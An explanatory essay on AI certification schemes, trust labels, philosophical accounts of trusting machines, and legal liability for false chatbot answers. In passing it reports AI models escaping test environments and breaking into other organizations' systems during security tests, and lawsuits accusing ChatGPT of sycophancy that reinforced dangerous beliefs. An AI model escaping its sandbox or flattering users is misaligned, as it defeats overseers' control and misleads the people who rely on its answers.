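An AI certificate can cover a company's procedures, a model's test results or what happens to the people who use the system. For a medical chatbot, a certificate might show that the company reviews reported errors, that the model passed a medical exam, or that patients who used the chatbot chose the right care more often than patients who didn't.

An AI model's results on its own can differ from the results people get when using it. In Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, the models did far better alone than with users. A certificate based on the models' own results would have looked excellent, but it would have been hard to justify one based on their users' results.

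Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine outcomes. They compare AI to a car, which buyers trust because of how it was built and how it performs in safety tests and on the road. They rated ten instruments, including laws, standards and labels, and found many strong on procedures and risk management. None required evidence that a system benefits its users. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label received the top rating for giving the market a recognizable signal.

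Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certificates with several levels, like the LEED scheme for green buildings. The lowest level would use evidence that many companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher levels would require stronger evidence of benefit. Independent assessors would examine the product in use and keep checking it after release. The researchers expect demand to come from large customers, as it did for SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that became a practical necessity once business customers insisted on it.

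There is a strong case for examining outcomes, because users care about them, but they are hard to measure. Showing that a chatbot helps patients requires a comparison with similar patients who don't use it, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results are in. Most companies would probably begin at the lowest level of certification, which rests largely on kinds of evidence the paper considers inadequate. Average benefit also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an assistant might help students get better marks overall and still invent some of its references.

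The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, has a stake in the idea. Catherine Feldman, one of the paper's authors, founded the council and leads a project to develop AI certifications, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Catherine Feldman*. People working on a new scheme therefore rated the existing ones, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. The paper reports no trial of outcome-based certification and acknowledges that buyers may care more about price, convenience or brand. An earlier report by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute (2024), which also favours certification, found limited demand for it and uncertainty about whether the standards were ready.

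### What exists in December 2026

The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organization controls its use or development of AI. In *The AI Trust Mark*, an article for Nemko, a company that offers its own trust mark, Fernández Peñalver (2026) calls it the leading international standard for AI governance.

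Outside certification bodies assess organizations against the standard. Certificates for management systems of this kind normally last three years, with yearly checks. A developer may release several models in that time without needing a new certificate, because the certificate covers the organization rather than its models. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate the standard strong on independent checking but give it the lowest rating for evidence of real-world impact. The standard affects the truth of answers only indirectly. A company with good procedures is more likely to find and fix errors, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for a chat assistant.

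The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against the law's requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether someone should get a loan. Article 43 lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves. The Act requires outside assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

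The EU AI Act's conformity assessment is more relevant to accuracy than ISO/IEC 42001, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and providers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. But a general chat assistant does not count as high-risk merely because people ask it about their health or debts, so most everyday answers fall outside these requirements.

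The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled most of these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

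These controls concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the last of these to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. The controls do not cover false answers, so a company could pass an audit of them even if its assistant regularly invented court cases.

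The accord is voluntary. As National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, it has no penalties, does not name the auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. In December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

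None of the three arrangements gives a user of a chat assistant a certified error rate for the kind of question they are asking.

### How people respond to AI labels

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a label makes people trust an AI system more. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found, in a Swiss survey of 302 people, that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the organization that issued them. Judging a seal by its issuer makes sense if the issuer's reputation comes from careful checking and not just from a familiar name.

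Calibrated trust should also depend on what the label covers. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested this with 520 people, who imagined they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much an adviser should invest for them. Some had a human adviser, and the rest had an automated one called FinBot. One FinBot group received no information about FinBot's quality. Another read that TÜV, a German inspection company known for checking cars, had certified that FinBot met the necessary standards, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

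Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a test, because it covers every possible input. It could show, for example, that FinBot never gives a risky portfolio to a cautious client, but it could not show that the portfolio will make money.

| Information about FinBot | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |

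The differences in trust and investment could easily be due to chance. Ignoring the certificate was reasonable, given the warning that came with it, but ignoring the proof is harder to justify unless people didn't believe it or cared only about profits. People felt they understood FinBot better with the proof than with no information. Learning whether the investment had made or lost money affected trust much more than the certificate or the proof did, although a single result can depend heavily on the market.

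A label can also affect people's impressions of qualities it does not cover. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not change their judgements of specific situations, but it made them see the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, a human quality that no inspection of a car's software could establish.

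OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the study *Certified But Imperfect*, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 versus 3.19) and were less watchful. Afterward, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed them more than an uncertified one did. They corrected their first impression only because they could see how well the system performed. A chat assistant's errors often go unnoticed, so a certificate's effect on trust might last much longer.

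When a trustworthiness label has several grades, people respond to the grade a product gets. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. The higher the grade, the more people trusted the product, wanted to use it and were willing to pay for it. The experiment shows that people can read such a label, but because the products did not exist, it could not test whether a real label would be accurate.

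Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium grade. A company that expects a low grade therefore does better to leave its product unlabelled, unless the law requires a label.

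## Institutions as a ground for trust

A patient who knows nothing about a doctor's record can still have good reason to follow the doctor's advice, because someone checked the doctor's training, the doctor can lose the right to practise, and an injured patient can sue. Philosophers disagree about what people are trusting when they trust an AI system, and whether similar arrangements can support that trust depends partly on the answer.

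### Whether people can trust a machine

Many philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance. Annette Baier distinguishes the two by whether a failure can be a betrayal or only a disappointment. A lamp that stops working disappoints the people who rely on it but doesn't betray them. For Baier and Karen Jones, trust also involves goodwill towards the person who trusts. Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment. On her account, trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid making ones they can't keep, whatever their motives.

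In 2020, the philosopher Mark Ryan concluded that people can rely on AI but not trust it. According to Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate, Ryan argues that AI has neither goodwill nor moral responsibility, so it can't be trusted in any sense that requires either. AI can meet a weaker definition, in which trust is only a rational estimate that something will perform as expected, but he considers that just reliance. Ryan would therefore replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson also worries that companies will use talk of trusting AI to blame the system for their own failures.

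Margit Sutrop accepts that machines are the wrong object of trust. In her view, people who say they trust an AI system really trust the individuals and institutions that develop and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. But people often hold a manufacturer responsible for a fault it did not foresee, so this objection does not rule out trust in developers.

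Philip Nickel sees trust as granting discretion. When a doctor lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care, the doctor gives it some of the authority to decide. The doctor expects the system to work as it should, but its developers have the duty to make sure it does. Durán and Pozzi reply that this again seems to be trust in the developers.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define the simplest form of trust as relying on something without monitoring it. A doctor may check a system's recommendations at first and stop after enough good results. Trust in this sense requires no goodwill from the machine. Durán and Pozzi doubt that it differs from reliance, since people can merely rely on something without monitoring it. The definition does clarify the practical decision of when to stop checking.

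Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from its functions, which can originate in the designer's intention or in history. A kitchen knife, for example, has the function of cutting because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist.

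Simion and Kelp's main example is a cancer detector designed to crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour. It follows its design perfectly, so on an account based only on the designer's commitments, it would be as trustworthy as a good detector. On their account, it is untrustworthy because cancer detectors exist to recognize tumours, and this function overrides the design. They also object that a system can meet Hawley's standard by doing nothing. A self-driving car that never accepts a destination breaks no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

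The function of a chat assistant is harder to identify. If people keep using one because it informs them, its false answers breach an obligation. But if they also keep using it because it agrees with them, flattery might count as one of its functions. To exclude flattery, Simion and Kelp would have to say that it doesn't really benefit the user, a judgement that must come from outside their theory.

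Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, gives the machine itself a larger role. He argues that AI systems have a "derived" form of intention, which comes from the people who design and use them. He adds that the more people plan around these systems, the more likely they are to feel betrayed by them. He concedes that vulnerability alone is not enough to cause this feeling, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them.

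Whether we call it trust or reliance makes little difference to someone deciding whether to act on an answer, because a wrong dose does the patient the same harm either way. The dispute matters more after something has gone wrong. Even with borrowed intentions, a program cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a person or an organization has to answer for the harm.

### Answers without a speaker

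The same gap appears when people learn things from a chatbot. If a student mentions being from Vermont, a listener normally believes it, assuming that the student knows and is sincere. Magnus argues that neither assumption holds for a chatbot, because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. He also finds that most methods people use to judge strangers' claims work badly for chatbots.

One way to judge a source is to test it on what one already knows. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's does. But ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science, then went wrong on a related idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. Only a handful of papers mention the thesis by that name. In one exchange, ChatGPT said Karl Popper was one of the three people it was named after. Checking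 for plausibility helps to rule out absurd answers like this one, which the name alone contradicts, but it doesn't show that a sensible-sounding answer is true.

Magnus's examples come from 2023, and some of his claims about the technology are out of date. Assistants can now search the web and link to what they find, which gives readers an established source to consult. The authority then belongs to the source, and only readers who open the link benefit from it. He also compares chatbots with Wikipedia, which people once distrusted because anyone could edit it. They came to accept it without having to learn who wrote each article, partly because Wikipedia adopted policies that made misinformation harder to insert.

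Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, explains that philosophers usually reserve the word "testimony" for speakers who can answer for the truth of what they say. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" for this reason, but she accepts that a passenger who learns that a machine produced the announcement still has good grounds to believe it. A likely reason is that a railway company runs the system, knows where its trains are and must deal with angry passengers if the announcement is wrong. An automated answer can be believable without a speaker if an organization is responsible for it.

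### Trust in rules and sanctions

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) apply this idea to AI as a whole. They argue that most researchers who study trust imagine a user who chooses a particular system and evaluates it. But members of the public are often subject to AI without choosing it or even knowing about it, for example when a bank uses it to screen loan applications. Nobody could assess every system that affects them. People can instead trust the institution, by which Knowles and Richards mean the rules for AI and the means of enforcing them, not the companies that make it.

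In an account that draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, an institution has three parts. It has signs that people can read, such as a doctor's white coat. It has norms, which stay credible only if breaking them leads to visible punishment. And it gives some people the power to act, ideally with checks on that power. Any of these can fail. For example, patients can't rely on a white coat if anyone in the hospital can wear one, and a safety rule does little to protect them if the inspector can't close a dangerous clinic.

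People judge an institution partly by how its representatives behave in public. According to Knowles and Richards, announcing that a harmful AI system has been withdrawn should increase trust in the institution, while concealing the withdrawal or letting companies certify themselves should reduce it. They argue that explaining to the public how AI works could also reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the systems themselves. Explanations should instead go to expert auditors with the authority to act on them.

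The paper does not test this theory. In a poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That fits the theory, but people can want oversight and still distrust AI once oversight exists. Surveys also find that people in emerging economies are more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones, which the theory would explain only if enforcement were more visible in emerging economies. Richards worked at IBM and had helped develop a type of AI documentation that the paper recommends building on.

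### What stands behind a doctor

Medical licensing shows how an institution can tie trust to trustworthiness. It keeps out people who lack the training before they can do harm, and it gives licensed doctors a reason to be careful, because they can lose their licence.

Incident reporting helps others avoid the same mistake. If a nurse confuses two drugs because their packaging looks alike, a report can lead other hospitals to separate them before anyone else is hurt. Pilots also report near misses, which are more common than crashes and can reveal the same faults. People are less likely to report mistakes if they expect punishment, so aviation authorities often protect those who report honest errors.

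Liability compensates people who have been harmed and gives companies a reason to prevent the harm. That reason is stronger when more victims can win a claim. Suppose a faulty product does €500 of damage in each of 1,000 homes, and preventing the fault would have cost €100,000. If one owner in ten wins compensation, the company pays €50,000, which is less than prevention would have cost, but if three in ten win, it pays €150,000, which is more. Rules about what a victim must prove can therefore decide whether a company fixes its product.

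Finally, a professional is responsible for the result, including any part that came from a machine. A patient who can't judge an AI system's diagnosis can rely on a doctor who has reviewed it. The lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT were fined because they were responsible for what they filed.

Responsibility doesn't guarantee that a professional will notice an error. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians with training in AI reasoned worse when the model's suggestions contained mistakes. A patient can sue a professional who approves whatever the system produces, but that professional adds little protection against errors. A citation is easy to look up, but checking a subtly wrong diagnosis may take as much work as making one. And most people who ask a chat assistant about their health do so without a doctor.

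### Which duties are binding in December 2026

A general chat assistant doesn't need a licence to answer medical or legal questions. Other parts of the system that supports trust in doctors have rough equivalents for AI, but few of them deal directly with false answers:

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | When it covers a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | When the error forms part of a serious risk or incident |
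| US consumer protection law | Yes | When the company deceived people or treated them unfairly |
| Defamation law | Yes | When the answer damages someone's reputation |
| New EU product liability rules | Yes, from 9 December 2026 | Unclear, and only if it causes certain kinds of damage |
| Developers' statements about honesty | Not by themselves | In principle always, but only as an aim |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to aviation's system of incident reporting. Its Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Developers who breach it can be fined 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

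These powers may face a first major test over incidents in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

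Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models that are still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, developers can't be sure how far this binding duty extends.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also asked for marketing materials. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* explains that the FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. A company can therefore face legal action for breaking even a voluntary promise, as TRUSTe did over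 its promise of yearly checks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both list honesty as an aim. An aim is harder to enforce than a promise, because a company that falls short can reply that it tried. If it had promised an error rate below 2%, a regulator could measure the rate. The law on deception may encourage vagueness, since a company that makes fewer specific promises is less likely to break one. Simion and Kelp's objection to Hawley applies here too, because avoiding commitments doesn't make a company trustworthy.

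In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter did not compel the companies to act. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

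Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that, in their complaints, the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it, which can lead it to reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the states win on this point, sycophancy could become a legal risk for developers as well as a technical problem.

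The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can include medically recognized psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company does not. In the earlier example, such rules could raise the share of owners who win compensation from one in ten to three in ten.

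But the directive does not treat information as a product, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out. If AI software in an insulin pump delivers the wrong dose, the injured patient can clearly bring a claim. If a chat assistant states the wrong dose and the patient follows it, a court would first have to decide whether the software was defective or merely supplied false information. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) notes that proving an AI malfunction and who is responsible for it is complex under traditional national laws.

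### Who has to check the answer

Companies often defend themselves by saying that users know AI can be wrong. Courts in two countries have reached opposite conclusions about this defence.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a user that the host had embezzled money from a gun-rights organization. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court held that a reasonable reader would not take the output as a statement of fact, given the warnings shown to users. It also found no negligence, after an expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

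A regional court in Munich took the opposite view in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) recounts the court's reply that people are not normally excused for a statement just because others could disprove it through further research. The court treated the claims as Google's own statements because none of the linked sources connected the publishers with the scams, and it issued a temporary injunction against the claims.

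The Munich court in effect identified a speaker behind a machine's answers, which philosophers say have none. Its view also fits better with how people behave, since many never open a source link and general warnings often have little effect. In *Google liable for hallucinations*, the psychologist Gary Marcus makes the related complaint that companies can't advertise their systems as brilliant and then blame users for believing them.

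The two rulings are not directly comparable, because they apply different laws to different products, and the German one is provisional. American law may still change. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck. Defamation law protects the people a false answer describes, not those who rely on it, so a user who loses money by following invented tax advice would need a different kind of claim.

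### Placing trust in institutions

Knowles and Richards want to promote public trust in AI. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. By that standard, visible rules and sanctions are valuable only if they make AI systems more trustworthy or help people recognize the trustworthy ones. Knowles and Richards expect them to do both, because developers who have to earn the public's trust are under pressure to deserve it.

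That pressure weakens if the industry gains influence over its regulator, a problem economists call *regulatory capture*. Engadget notes that the FTC's chairman also belongs to a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. His two aims may conflict, but this doesn't show that the agency has been captured, and it has subpoenaed two of the country's leading AI companies.

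Institutions can also be slow. The Commission proposed the new Product Liability Directive in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the necessary national law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline. A product already on the market stays under the old rules unless a company substantially modifies it.

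Even a well-established institution can be trusted too much. Durán and Pozzi describe Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients had little reason to suspect her, because health services normally check their doctors' degrees and people reasonably assume they have done so.

Some people may have good reason to trust an institution less than most do. Chen points to algorithms that judges and parole officers have used to predict reoffending, which have shown bias against some marginalized groups. Official approval of a system may do little to reassure people in those groups, and their distrust may be better calibrated than the trust of people the system treats fairly.

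Trust in institutions therefore needs calibrating too, and visible punishment is not a reliable guide to how well an institution works. Suppose the companies under one regulator commit ten serious breaches a year, and it punishes eight. The companies under another commit 100, and it punishes ten. The second regulator announces more penalties and may look stricter, but it misses 90 breaches while the first misses two. To tell which works better, someone would have to look for the missed breaches, for example by inspecting a random sample of companies, much as undercover testers try to carry fake weapons through airport security.
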